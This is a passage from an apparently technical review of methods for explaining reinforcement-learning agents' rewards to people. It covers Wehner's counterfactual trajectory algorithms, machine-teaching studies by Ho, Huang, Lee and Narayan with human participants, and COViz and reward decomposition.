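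The algorithms rescale each criterion to between 0 and 1, using the most extreme values found in trial runs, and combine them in a weighted sum called the quality value, ρ. The best weights may depend on who is learning from the pairs, so Wehner and colleagues propose a calibration phase that generates pairs with many random sets of weights, tests how much the learner learns from the pairs each set produces, and keeps the best set.

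### Two ways of finding the counterfactual

Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to evaluate moves by playing out many random continuations. Here the search looks for a pair with a high ρ instead of a win. Each node in the tree is a counterfactual trajectory so far, and each branch is a possible next action. One additional action ends the trajectory. From a given starting state, the algorithm repeats four steps:

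1. Selection: it moves through the tree to a node with untried actions. Along the way, it chooses the action with the highest Q(s,a) + 2C_p√(2 ln N(s) / N(s,a)), the formula given by Wehner. Q is the estimated quality, N counts visits, and C_p controls how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried.
2. Expansion: it adds a node for one of the untried actions.
3. Simulation: it takes random actions until the trajectory ends, with a 35 per cent chance of stopping at each step. It then pairs the result with a stretch of the original of the same length and calculates ρ.
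4. Back-propagation: it uses this ρ to update the estimates for the nodes it passed through.

After ten rounds, the algorithm takes the action with the highest estimate and searches again from there, until it chooses to end the trajectory. It does this for every state in the original trajectory and keeps the pair with the highest ρ.

Deviate and Continue is simpler. At each state in the original trajectory, it samples actions from the agent's policy until one leads to a state the original did not visit. It makes three such deviations in a row and then follows the policy, with a 55 per cent chance of stopping at each step. It also keeps the pair with the highest ρ. For example, it might send the delivery robot into the mud at the fork before the patch, keep it off the original route for two more steps and then let it head for the destination.

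Both algorithms stay close to what the agent would plausibly do. The tree search discards any action that the policy would take with a probability of 0.3 per cent or less, and Deviate and Continue draws its deviations from the policy. This excludes most comparisons between paths the agent would never take. If the delivery robot almost never enters a manhole, neither algorithm is likely to produce a pair that shows whether the penalty is 50 or 500. Wehner and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 10 per cent and found no significant effect on ρ. But ρ could not have reflected this loss of information, because none of the six criteria measures whether a pair reveals something about places the agent avoids.

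To compare the algorithms, Wehner and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs with each, using a different random set of weights for every pair. The baseline picked a random starting state and took random actions, with a 15 per cent chance of stopping at each step.

| | Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization | Deviate and Continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality value | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.1 |
| Seconds per pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
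| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Average starting step, out of 75 | 20.96 | 20.45 | 42.58 |

The weights averaged 0.5, so pairs with perfect scores on all six criteria would have averaged 3. The differences in quality are statistically significant but modest compared with the differences in computing time. At these speeds, 1,000 pairs take about four hours with the tree search, an hour and a half with Deviate and Continue, and 40 seconds with random generation. The tree search led mostly because it scored higher on realisticness, while Deviate and Continue did slightly better on validity and state importance.

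Both algorithms tended to branch off early, when more people still needed rescuing and the rewards varied more. The tree search's trajectories were also fewer than three steps long on average. Pairs this short can show little of the multi-step behaviour that trajectories were partly meant to show.

### The trouble with average reward

The definition of a pair allows trajectories of different lengths, and comparing their average rewards can mislead. Suppose the delivery robot can reach its destination in six actions through one mud patch or in ten actions around it. With penalties of 1 per action and 3 for mud, the muddy route totals −9 and the detour totals −10, so the robot drives through the mud. But the muddy route averages −1.5 per action and the detour −1.0. A viewer who sees only the averages would conclude that the reward function favours the detour.

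Both algorithms avoid this contradiction by cutting the two trajectories to the same length. The first six actions of the detour total −6 and average −1.0, compared with −9 and −1.5 for the muddy route, so the shortened detour scores higher on both measures.

They still give the wrong impression of which route the robot prefers, because the cut removes the last four actions of the detour. The pair would even score well on realisticness, since the counterfactual earns more than what the robot did. If the robot also earns 26 for the delivery, the pair instead exaggerates the muddy route's advantage. The muddy route then earns 17 and the first six actions of the detour still earn −6, a difference of 23, although the complete routes differ by only 1. Such a pair therefore shows a viewer how much reward is collected during those six steps, but it doesn't reliably show which complete route the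 agent would choose. The two stretches also usually end in different states, so potential shaping can change the difference between their rewards.

Wehner tested a version of Deviate and Continue that would help with both problems by ending the pair when the two paths crossed instead of at a random point. On the delivery robot's map, the comparison could then run from the fork to the destination, and the totals of −9 and −10 would rank the routes correctly. The viewer would need to see totals because paths that meet can have different lengths.

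This version achieved an average quality value of 1.338, not significantly different from the 1.347 for random endings. Wehner chose random endings because adjusting the chance of stopping could raise ρ further. None of the six criteria rewards a common end state, so this choice is not evidence that random endings explain the reward better.

### A neural network in place of a person

The test took place in Emergency, a simulated burning building on a 6 × 6 grid. The agent, seven people and some obstacles start in random positions, and a fire extinguisher stands in one corner. In each of 75 steps, the agent can move, interact with a neighbouring cell or stand still. The true reward is 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent at the extinguisher.

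Wehner and colleagues trained a policy on this true reward and recorded 1,000 of its trajectories as expert demonstrations. They then used adversarial IRL, which trains two neural networks against each other. One learns a reward function that distinguishes the expert's trajectories from those of a new policy, and the other learns that policy, aiming to make its trajectories hard to distinguish from the expert's. The pairs explain the learned reward function. The new policy generated 1,000 original trajectories, and each method made one pair from each trajectory, giving 800 pairs for training and 200 for testing.

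A four-layer neural network stood in for a person. For each trajectory in a pair, it received 46 handcrafted features instead of the grid, such as the number of people rescued, the average distance to the nearest person and the number of steps at the extinguisher. A person would have to notice that these things might matter. But features that summarise a whole trajectory leave out details of single steps that a person could see.

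The network learned two tasks. In the single task, it predicted the average reward of each trajectory separately. In the contrastive task, it predicted the difference between them. Writing M for the network's prediction and R for the average reward from the learned function, the errors to minimise were

L_single = (M(t_org) − R(t_org))² + (M(t_cf) − R(t_cf))²

L_contrastive = [(M(t_org) − M(t_cf)) − (R(t_org) − R(t_cf))]²

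The two tasks shared all the layers except the last. Wehner and colleagues included the second because people learn from counterfactuals by comparing outcomes.

The measure of success was the Pearson correlation between the network's predictions and the actual rewards on unseen pairs. It ignores scale and any constant offset, which Wehner and colleagues consider appropriate because neither changes the best policy. This is true in Emergency, where every episode lasts 75 steps, but not for the delivery robot, which could keep gaining reward by wandering forever if 2 were added to the reward for every action.

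Wehner reports correlations on a combined test set with 200 pairs from each method. Networks trained on pairs from the tree search reached 0.59 on the contrastive task and 0.60 on the single task. Those trained on Deviate and Continue pairs reached 0.53 and 0.51, and those trained on random pairs reached 0.15 and 0.31. A correlation of 0.60 means that the predictions account for about 36 per cent of the variance in the rewards, so the network learned something general about the reward function but missed much of it. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons, including too few pairs, situations that the pairs did not cover, and information lost in the 46 features. The learned reward function was also noisy and often gave different rewards in apparently similar situations.

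All the networks, including those trained on random pairs, scored at least 0.95 on unseen pairs from the method that generated their training pairs. The methods differed in how well the learning carried over to other kinds of pairs, and the composition of the test set may have affected this. Both search algorithms produce short pairs that start early, while random pairs are longer and start later. Two thirds of the test set was therefore unfamiliar to the networks trained on random pairs, which may partly explain their low scores. Because a third of the test set came from the method that generated each network's training pairs, the correlation on unfamiliar pairs was probably below 0.60.

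The ranking of the two algorithms also depended on the learner. When Wehner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a linear model, Deviate and Continue outperformed the tree search and random pairs on both tasks. All the correlations were low, between 0.1 and 0.4, so this is weak evidence for Deviate and Continue. But it suggests that the tree search's advantage may not extend to other learners, including people.

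The comparison with random pairs tests whether choosing pairs carefully helps, but not whether contrast itself helps, because the networks in all three groups learned from pairs of trajectories with a common start and a reward for each. Testing contrast would require another group that learned from the same amount of data without the pairing, as 1,600 separate trajectories with their rewards. If that group did as well, the benefit would come from seeing trajectories with their rewards rather than from the contrast.

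Wehner argues indirectly that contrast helps. The same criteria tended to make pairs informative for both the contrastive task and the single task, so learning from differences may also help a learner judge single trajectories. Wehner speculates that this would make pairs better than single trajectories for people too. Another experiment in the thesis gives this argument little support. When Wehner varied the weight of the contrastive task relative to the single task from one eighth to 40, performance on neither task showed a trend. This is unsurprising, because the network already receives both rewards during training, so their difference adds no new information. A person might still benefit from seeing the trajectories together if the comparison draws attention to what changed, but an experiment on a network can't test that.

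The experiments also used only one learned reward function in one environment. They measured how well a learner could predict that function, but not whether it could spot where the function differs from the true reward, which a person would need to do before giving better demonstrations.

### Which criteria mattered

To find out which criteria make pairs informative, Wehner and colleagues drew 30 random sets of weights and used the tree search to generate 1,000 pairs with each. They trained ten networks on each set of pairs and calculated the rank correlation between each criterion's weight and the networks' success. Validity had the strongest correlation on both tasks. Realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance had moderate correlations, while sparsity's was close to zero or slightly negative.

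With only 30 sets of weights, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and training more networks on each set doesn't lower this threshold. The order of the middle criteria is therefore uncertain. The ranking also changed when Wehner and colleagues repeated the analysis. With Deviate and Continue, validity was still strongest on the contrastive task, but realisticness stood out on the single task. With the tree search and a linear model, realisticness came first on both.

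Validity may have mattered because larger differences in reward give a network a wider range of values to learn from and may be easier to distinguish from the noise in this reward function. But a person who sees only which trajectory scores higher would learn more from a small difference than from a large one.

The sparsity result is less informative than it looks, because most of the candidate pairs were already short. In a separate analysis of Deviate and Continue, the chosen pair averaged 92 per cent of the best candidate's sparsity score, even though the weights were random. Raising the weight on sparsity could therefore make little difference.

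There is also a tension with the best set of weights for the tree search, which weighted sparsity at 0.851. The other weights were 0.982 for validity, 0.98 for proximity, 0.576 for diversity, 0.528 for state importance and 0.303 for realisticness. Wehner and colleagues say the high weight on sparsity may be a fluke.

The main text reports that this set was best for both algorithms and suggests that the right priorities may not depend on the algorithm. But according to the appendix, the two algorithms shared a best set only on the single task, and that was a different set, with a sparsity weight of 0.657. On the contrastive task, Deviate and Continue did best with a third set.

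Wehner and colleagues expect that short pairs could matter much more to people than to a neural network, because people can reason about only a few features at once, while a network can adjust to dozens. In the separate analysis, diversity had the least influence on which pair the algorithm chose, partly because a new pair rarely differs much from hundreds of earlier ones. Diversity might also matter more to someone who sees only a handful of pairs.

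The calibration phase is supposed to find the right weights for each learner, but the version that Wehner and colleagues used for the network would be impractical for a person. It used thirty sets of weights with 800 training pairs each, or 24,000 pairs in total. Wehner acknowledges that showing someone even 800 pairs is not feasible and hopes that people can learn from far fewer examples than a network needs.

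## Experiments with people: demonstrations chosen to differ from what the learner expects

Wehner and colleagues' neural network learned from hundreds of pairs of trajectories. A person who wants to know how a delivery robot trades off mud against distance will probably watch only a handful of examples, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. Most experiments with people have used plain demonstrations, with only implicit contrasts in some of them.

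### Showing a task and doing it

People who teach by demonstration already take into account what a viewer might otherwise think. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) built and tested a model of this behaviour in *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016.

Suppose two equally short routes lead to a destination, one clean and one muddy, and an observer wants to know whether the driver minds mud. A driver who doesn't mind takes each route half the time. A driver who does mind takes the clean one 95 per cent of the time. If the observer starts out undecided and sees a muddy drive, Bayes' rule gives a 91 per cent probability that the driver doesn't mind. After a clean drive, the probability is 34 per cent. In the model, a teacher chooses a path j to convey a reward function R with probability

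P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ_j′ P_observing(R | j′)^α

Here P_observing(R | j) is the observer's belief in R after seeing j. A higher α makes the teacher favour informative paths more strongly. With α = 1, a teacher who doesn't mind mud takes the muddy route 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone who is only making a delivery.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others had to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clear earlier than another of the same length. People showing a partner the goal took the clearer route in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task.

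The second experiment, with 58 people, used a reward function with several features. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. All the participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the showing group also earned the points that another person would win on a different grid after watching them. They crossed a greater variety of safe colours than the other group and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, which were always safe. They also revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group.

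These detours did not lower the reward, because safe tiles had no penalty. The delivery robot loses 1 for every action, so if it drove in loops to demonstrate something, a viewer who assumed its behaviour was optimal would draw the wrong conclusion. The algorithms in the rest of this section therefore show only optimal behaviour and choose the situations in which to show it.

Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered the reward weights more accurately from the showing paths than from the doing paths. They did not report how well other people learned from the same paths.

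A learner who knows that someone is teaching her could infer more. After seeing a drive that stays out of the mud, she can reason that a teacher who didn't mind mud would probably have driven through it. In the example, this lowers the probability that the driver doesn't mind mud from 34 to 24 per cent. But if the driver was only making a delivery, not teaching, her conclusion is too strong.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, tested both kinds of learner, again algorithms, on the data from the coloured tiles. The learner designed to interpret demonstrations as teaching did no better than the plain one, even when people were teaching. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they adapt their behaviour to a learner, and found some evidence for this. Their result is a reason for caution about methods such as Brown and Niekum's, which draw conclusions from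 the demonstrations a teacher chose not to give.

### Allowing for inexact inference

A robot that teaches people needs a model of how they learn. Suppose a viewer who has seen the robot's two-action detour wonders whether the mud penalty could be 1.9. With that penalty, driving through the mud would have been better by 0.1, so an exact learner would rule out 1.9, but a person may not notice such a small difference.

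*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) compared exact inference with five approximate models in a study of a simulated self-driving car. Some of these models eliminate a set of reward weights only if the car's best trajectory under those weights is far enough from the one the person saw. Others make the weights gradually less likely as the distance grows. The distance can be the difference in reward, the physical distance between the trajectories, or whether they follow different strategies, such as merging in front of another car instead of behind it.

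For each model, an algorithm chose up to ten examples from 21,216 traffic situations, each with one other car on a three-lane highway. It chose the examples that would most increase the learner's belief in the true weights. With exact inference, it stopped after one example. Every candidate set of weights produced a slightly different best trajectory in that situation, so a perfect observer would be able to identify the true weights from it alone.

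The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After watching the examples, each participant saw six new situations and picked the car's trajectory from four options. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the researchers made the rating negative when the choice was wrong.

The best model, which used physical distance and elimination, led to higher scores than exact inference (p = .025). The p-value overstates this evidence, because Huang and colleagues selected the model for scoring highest of the five in the same data. The other approximate models did little better than exact inference, although they showed more examples. Across conditions, the number of examples barely correlated with scores (r = 0.03).

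A follow-up compared the best model's examples with eight situations picked at random. The model's examples again led to higher scores, but the difference was not significant (p = .23).

The researchers found that participants who had seen one strategy in a type of situation but not its opposite did worse on the opposite strategy than those who had seen neither. For example, people who had seen the car merge in front of others tended to think that it always did so. A learner that made exact inferences would not make this mistake, because a true example can only rule out wrong reward weights.

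Huang and colleagues then made the algorithm add examples until they covered every strategy. With these additions, the best model beat random examples (p = .049), while random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = .159). The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses. For the delivery robot, covering both strategies would mean showing it going round the mud on one map and through it on another. In theory, these demonstrations set upper and lower bounds on the mud penalty, but people may need both simply to see that the robot does not always do the same thing.

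### When the most informative demonstrations do not help

In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested the demonstrations that Set Cover Optimal Teaching selects. The study had 54 participants and used three small grid games, including the delivery robot. In each game, participants watched two or three demonstrations and then, on new maps, drew the path they thought was best.

People drew an optimal path 61 per cent of the time after seeing the most informative demonstrations, 65 per cent after moderately informative ones and 67 per cent after the least informative ones. These differences were not significant (p = .30), but participants rated theoretically more informative demonstrations as less informative.

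A second study gave 108 people five demonstrations per game. Lee and colleagues expected an easy-to-difficult order to work best, but the reverse order gave nearly identical results. Showing only highly informative demonstrations also made no difference overall, but people who saw them did better on hard tests than those who saw the easy-to-difficult order (46 versus 34 per cent).

The appearance of the maps mattered more. Some participants saw uncluttered maps that changed little from one demonstration to the next, so a single new patch of mud might explain why the robot took a different route. On hard tests, they drew an optimal path 45 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people who saw cluttered, dissimilar maps.

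Lee and colleagues concluded that the problem was probably their measure of information, which relies on the one-step foils of standard IRL. In one of these foils, the robot starts to go round the mud and then drives through it. No reward function in the delivery game would produce that path, so a person is unlikely to imagine it and more likely to imagine the robot avoiding the mud all the way.

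### Simulating what the learner expects

The method that Lee and colleagues published in 2022 generates its foils from the person's likely beliefs. They call it counterfactual scaffolding, after the educational practice of giving learners temporary support. It works as follows:

1. Start with the set of reward weights that the person may believe. For a newcomer, the only assumption is that actions have a cost.
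2. Draw a sample of weights from this set.
3. For every map that the robot could use for a demonstration, plan the path that a robot with each of the sampled weights would take.
4. Compare each of these imagined paths with the real robot's path, and write the difference as an inequality on the weights.
5. Show the demonstration whose inequalities shrink the set of beliefs the most. The measure is the area of the set before the demonstration divided by its area afterwards.
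6. Remove the weights that the demonstration rules out and return to step 2. Stop when no demonstration would shrink the set further.

Suppose a viewer has seen the two-action detour and so believes that the mud penalty is at least 2. The algorithm samples penalties of 2.5, 5 and 10. She would learn nothing from another map with a two-action detour, because a robot with any of these penalties would take the detour, as the real one does. She would also learn nothing from a map where the detour adds 20 actions, because they would all drive through the mud.

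If the detour adds four actions, robots with penalties of 5 and 10 would go round, but the real one drives through. Seeing this would shrink the arc of possible weights by a factor of about 2.1. With a six-action detour, only the robot with a penalty of 10 would behave differently from the real one, and the arc would shrink by a factor of about 1.6. Of these four maps, the algorithm would show the one with the four-action detour.

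The rule always selects the largest step. If another map had a ten-action detour around three patches, the robot would again drive through, which would show that the penalty is at most 3.33. The ratio would be about 2.7, so the algorithm would select this map even though the viewer would have to weigh three patches against ten actions.

Lee and colleagues also tried introducing features gradually. In the delivery game, the first demonstrations would involve only mud and the number of actions, the next only battery recharging and the number of actions, and the last all three.

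Participants saw only the selected demonstrations, never the imagined paths.

### Measuring how hard a test is

The same model of beliefs gives a measure of how hard it is to predict the robot's path on a new map. Of all the weights that the person may believe, the measure counts those that would lead to the correct path, and a lower count means a harder test.

Suppose the viewer now believes that the mud penalty is between 2 and 4. A test with one patch and a two-action detour is easy, because the robot would take the detour at any penalty in this range. A harder map could have two strips of mud, each three patches wide, with a detour of eight extra actions around the first and ten around the second. The robot goes around the first strip and crosses the second. It would make both choices only if the penalty were between 2.67 and 3.33, a third of the range she considers possible.

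In the 2022 study, Lee and colleagues used this measure to sort the tests into three levels, assuming that participants had learned only whether each weight was positive or negative. Participants drew an optimal path in 86 per cent of easy tests, 71 per cent of medium ones and 40 per cent of hard ones, and they were less confident on harder tests. The 2021 measure was based only on how many weights would produce the correct path, not on the learner's beliefs. With that measure, the figures were 89, 68 and 36 per cent. The two studies used different tests and demonstrations, so it is unclear whether taking beliefs into account improved the measure.

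### Easy tests, hard tests and effort

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online for the 2022 study and analysed data from 212 after removing four outliers. Everyone played three games: the delivery game, a game with two kinds of tile that carried different penalties, and a game in which a skateboard or a marked path reduced the penalty for moving. Abstract shapes stood in for mud and skateboards so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about them. The researchers told participants which features mattered but not how much.

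In each game, participants watched five or seven demonstrations and then drew the robot's path on six new maps. For half of the participants, the algorithm had selected the demonstrations by simulating the learner's expectations, and for the other half it had used the one-step foils from 2021. In each half, only some participants were introduced to the features gradually.

Simulating expectations made no overall difference to the share of optimal paths (p = .49). It lowered performance on easy tests from 90 to 83 per cent (p = .002) and raised it on hard tests from 37 to 44 per cent (p = .048). Participants also reported more mental effort and watched the demonstrations slightly more often, 1.23 times each compared with 1.15.

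The results for the four groups complicate this picture:

| How the algorithm chose demonstrations | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests | Median mental effort, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step foils, features together | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 2 |
| One-step foils, features introduced gradually | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 2 |
| Simulated expectations, features together | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 2 |
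| Simulated expectations, features introduced gradually | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 3 |

The whole loss on easy tests comes from the group in the third row, who saw demonstrations based on simulated expectations without a gradual introduction of features. Lee and colleagues also changed the selection rule for this group in two of the games. They had the algorithm pick demonstrations with about 70 per cent of the greatest possible gain, because it would otherwise have chosen fewer demonstrations than for the other groups.

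The complete method, in the last row, did as well as any other on easy tests and scored highest on hard ones, though its lead there over each of the other three groups was not significant. It also took more effort than any of the others.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations differed too much from what people expected. They didn't ask participants about their expectations before each demonstration, so they couldn't check whether the algorithm had guessed these correctly or whether surprise was what helped on the hard tests.

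The comparison is also weak evidence about the value of contrast itself, because both selection methods used foils. By the end, the demonstrations in all four groups had narrowed the possible weights to the same area, so the groups had the same information in theory and differed in which demonstrations conveyed it and in what order. No group saw the foil, so the extra effort may have come from having to imagine it, but the study can't confirm this.

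### Adding tests and feedback

An algorithm that chooses all its demonstrations in advance can't react when a learner fails to learn from one of them. Lee, Admoni and Simmons, in *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency*, describe the aim as showing behaviour that differs "just enough" from what the learner expects. It has to differ enough to teach her something, but not so much that she can't make sense of it. The right amount depends on what she has understood so far.

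Lee, Simmons and Admoni therefore added tests during the teaching in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024). Each lesson covers a few related facts, such as the lower and upper limits on the mud penalty. After the demonstrations, the person predicts the robot's path on a new map. If she is wrong, she receives feedback on how her path differs from the correct one, then sees a simpler demonstration of the point she missed and takes another test. If she fails again, the tests and feedback continue without further demonstrations until she gets one right.

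This required a model of the learner that allows for beliefs the demonstrations should have ruled out. Suppose a viewer has seen both detour demonstrations, so the algorithm assumes she believes the mud penalty is between 2 and 4. In a test, she sends the robot on a six-action detour round one patch, which makes sense only if the penalty is at least 6. If the algorithm had discarded every penalty above 4, none of the remaining penalties would fit her answer.

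The new version represents her possible beliefs as a cloud of particles, each of which is one set of reward weights. A demonstration reduces the weight of the particles that conflict with it, especially those further from the boundary, but doesn't remove them immediately. A wrong answer can then increase the weight of some of them again. If the evidence conflicts too strongly with the whole cloud, the algorithm resets it.

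The researchers recruited 206 people and assigned them to three groups. The first group saw only demonstrations, chosen in advance with the 2022 method. The second also took tests and received feedback, and the third received the additional demonstrations and tests as well. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group, at 11 in the delivery game and 22 in the harder skateboard game. The researchers excluded two people from the third group, one who made no mistakes during the teaching and so never received the extra help, and one who needed an unusually large number of tests.

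The main measure this time was regret, or lost reward, which distinguishes a near miss from a bad mistake, unlike a count of optimal paths. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full programme. The full programme reduced regret by 43 per cent compared with demonstrations alone (p = .027). The group given tests and feedback did not differ significantly from either of the others.

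Most of the benefit came from the skateboard game, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. A skateboard is worth fetching only if it saves enough on the rest of the journey, so participants had to consider two distances at once.

People in the full programme predicted the robot better but did not rate their own understanding higher. In the skateboard game, those who received tests and feedback without extra demonstrations found the teaching less usable than those who only watched. Lee and colleagues suggest that people get frustrated when they discover a gap in their knowledge and get no more help.

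The feedback explicitly contrasts the learner's path with the robot's. The algorithm doesn't need to guess the foil, because the learner has just drawn it. But the study can't isolate the effect of this contrast, because people in the full programme also practised the task that the researchers later tested them on and received demonstrations that addressed their mistakes. The group that received only tests and feedback comes closest to isolating the contrast, and its improvement was not significant.

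*Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to groups, where a demonstration that suits one member may be too easy or too difficult for another. The method combines models of what the members know into a representation of the team's knowledge.

### Correcting a common mistake

Another way to avoid guessing the foil is to look at the mistakes earlier learners made. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (completed in May 2025, posted in August 2026), Narayan did this with data from Lee and colleagues' 2024 study. The idea comes from mathematics teaching, where pupils who explain and correct a wrong solution often do better on a later test than pupils who only solve problems.

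For each test in the course, Narayan looked for a wrong path that accounted for most of the errors. If there was none, she grouped paths that had the same total reward and could have come from the same false belief. For example, two different routes across the mud might both come from the belief that the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two actions. She then used the more common route.

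Everyone in the experiment saw the same demonstrations and maps for the delivery and skateboard games. The control group predicted the robot's path in each test. A second group also explained their predictions in writing. A third group saw the common wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, then drew and explained the correct one.

In every group, including the control group, people who drew a wrong path then saw it beside the correct one. The experiment therefore tests whether explaining an answer, or correcting somebody else's mistake, adds anything to this contrastive feedback, not whether contrast is better than no contrast.

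The first session had 39 participants, and 30 of them returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Four were that the group with wrong paths would draw more optimal paths and have lower regret, and that its performance on each measure would decline less by the second test. The other two were that this group would give higher ratings for improved understanding and report more mental effort.

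Narayan nevertheless suggests that explanations and wrong examples help people remember what they learned. In the second test, the control group drew fewer optimal paths than in the first, while the other two groups drew more. Regret rose in the control group and fell most in the group that only explained their predictions. Neither difference between the groups was close to significant (p = .59 for optimal paths and p = .23 for regret).

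Only 12, 8 and 10 people returned, so one or two unusual participants could produce trends like these. The group that only explained their predictions lost five of its 13 members between the sessions, compared with two of 14 in the control group, so those who came back may have been more motivated. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

Most of the methods in this section are based on the assumption that people learn from demonstrations by inferring rewards, and the written explanations provide some evidence on whether they do. Two coders sorted 363 explanations by the kind of reasoning they contained and agreed on 78 per cent of those they both read. Of the 25 participants who gave explanations, 15 mostly reasoned as in IRL, weighing the costs and benefits of features. One of them wrote that fetching an object would add too much distance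 to be worthwhile. Only two mostly imitated earlier demonstrations. Another four mainly restated the task, three mostly described how confident or confused they were, and one fitted no category.

Lee and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the optional comments from their 2021 studies. More comments resembled IRL than resembled imitation or were unclear, and IRL was more common among people who had seen five demonstrations than among those who had seen two or three. But they noted that their tutorials may have encouraged this reasoning by naming the reward features and explaining that a path's score depended on the features' weights. Someone who watches a robot in the street gets no such introduction and may not know that its behavior depends on weighted features.

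In Narayan's study, people who reasoned as in IRL generally predicted the robot's behavior better than the others did. This may mean that the strategy works, or that people who had worked out the rewards found it easier to write about them.

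## Experiments with people: two outcomes shown side by side

Participants in Lee and colleagues' experiments watched what the robot did and had to imagine the alternative, at least until they made a mistake in a test. Other researchers showed participants the alternative on screen. In most of these studies, the researchers wrote the reward function themselves, so they could check whether people had understood it.

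### Forcing a different action

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization). It adapts DISAGREEMENTS, Amitai and Amir's earlier algorithm for comparing two agents. DISAGREEMENTS runs one agent until it reaches a state where the other would act differently, then follows each agent separately for a few steps and shows both paths. According to Narayanan and colleagues, people who saw these comparisons were better at picking the better agent than people who saw a complete summary of each agent.

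COViz needs only one agent. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent in a simulator. The study used 200 runs.
2. At every state, force the agent to take its second-best action, then let it follow its policy for seven steps.
3. Return to the original state and let the agent continue with the action it prefers.
4. Pair each forced path with what the agent really did from that state, rank the pairs, and show the top four.

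Wehner and colleagues' algorithms compare many possible counterfactuals for the same starting state, but COViz generates only one. Its ranking therefore chooses between situations. The importance of a state sᵢ is

Im(sᵢ) = |V(sᵖᵢ₊ₖ) − V(s^qᵢ₊ₖ)|

where k is the number of steps, sᵖᵢ₊ₖ is the last state on the path the agent chose, and s^qᵢ₊ₖ is the last state on the forced path. V is the agent's own estimate of the reward it will collect from a state onwards. If the chosen path ends in a state worth 20 and the forced path in a state worth 12, the importance is 8.

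The study used a simulated highway, where the agent drives a green car among blue ones. In the videos, a red rectangle starts on top of the green car and moves away from it as the two paths diverge. The videos show no rewards, so a viewer learns only that the agent preferred one path to the other.

### Why one changed action often shows nothing

A car that brakes for one step can speed up again at the next, and after seven steps may be almost where it would have been anyway. Amitai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried ranking states instead by how much better the agent rated one action than another. In the states this selected, the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that the two trajectories were nearly identical.

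The delivery robot example shows why. Suppose the robot is at a fork where the direct route takes four actions and crosses a mud patch, and the detour takes six. With a mud penalty of 3, the robot prefers the detour. COViz forces it to take the first step of the direct route. Continuing from there gives a total reward of −6, for three actions and the mud, while going back to the fork and taking the detour gives −7. The robot therefore continues, and the viewer sees both routes.

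If the penalty for mud is 5, carrying on has a total of −8, so on the forced path the robot takes one step forward, turns back and goes round the mud as before. A careful viewer could work out from the turn that the penalty is at least 4, but never sees the robot in the mud. The higher the penalty, the less likely a single forced action is to show what the robot is avoiding.

These forced paths resemble the one-step foils that Lee and colleagues thought people were unlikely to imagine. With COViz, people don't have to imagine them, but the paths may still be uninformative. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. Wehner and colleagues' Deviate and Continue algorithm already does this by making three deviations in a row.

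Ranking by the last state removes pairs that end in equally good positions, which can include useful ones. V counts only future reward, so the formula leaves out rewards and penalties from the seven steps themselves. On the map with a mud penalty of 3, both routes reach the destination within seven steps, so the last states are equally good and the importance is zero, even though viewers need pairs like this to learn about mud. In theory, pairs with a common end state are also the safest to compare. The problem is less serious on the highway, where there is no destination and a car that ends in a different lane or at a different speed will usually earn different rewards afterwards.

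### Splitting the expected reward into parts

Amitai and colleagues compared COViz with reward decomposition, which shows numbers instead of paths. It starts from the Q-value, the total reward an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If the reward function is a sum of named components, such as one for speed and one for staying in the right lane, the agent can learn a separate Q-value for each component c and act on their sum:

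Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Van Seijen and colleagues introduced this design in 2017 to make learning more efficient. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed showing the separate values to people as bars.

At the delivery robot's fork, the bars for the direct route would be −4 for actions and −3 for mud, and the bars for the detour would be −6 for actions and 0 for mud. A viewer who knows how many actions and mud patches each route involves can calculate both penalties from the bars. If she saw only the two paths without numbers, she could infer only that crossing the mud is at least as bad as taking two extra actions.

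The bars are easy to misread, however, because a bar's length depends on both how often the agent expects to collect a reward and how much that reward counts each time. On the direct route, the bar for actions is longer than the bar for mud, although the penalty for one mud patch is three times the penalty for one action.

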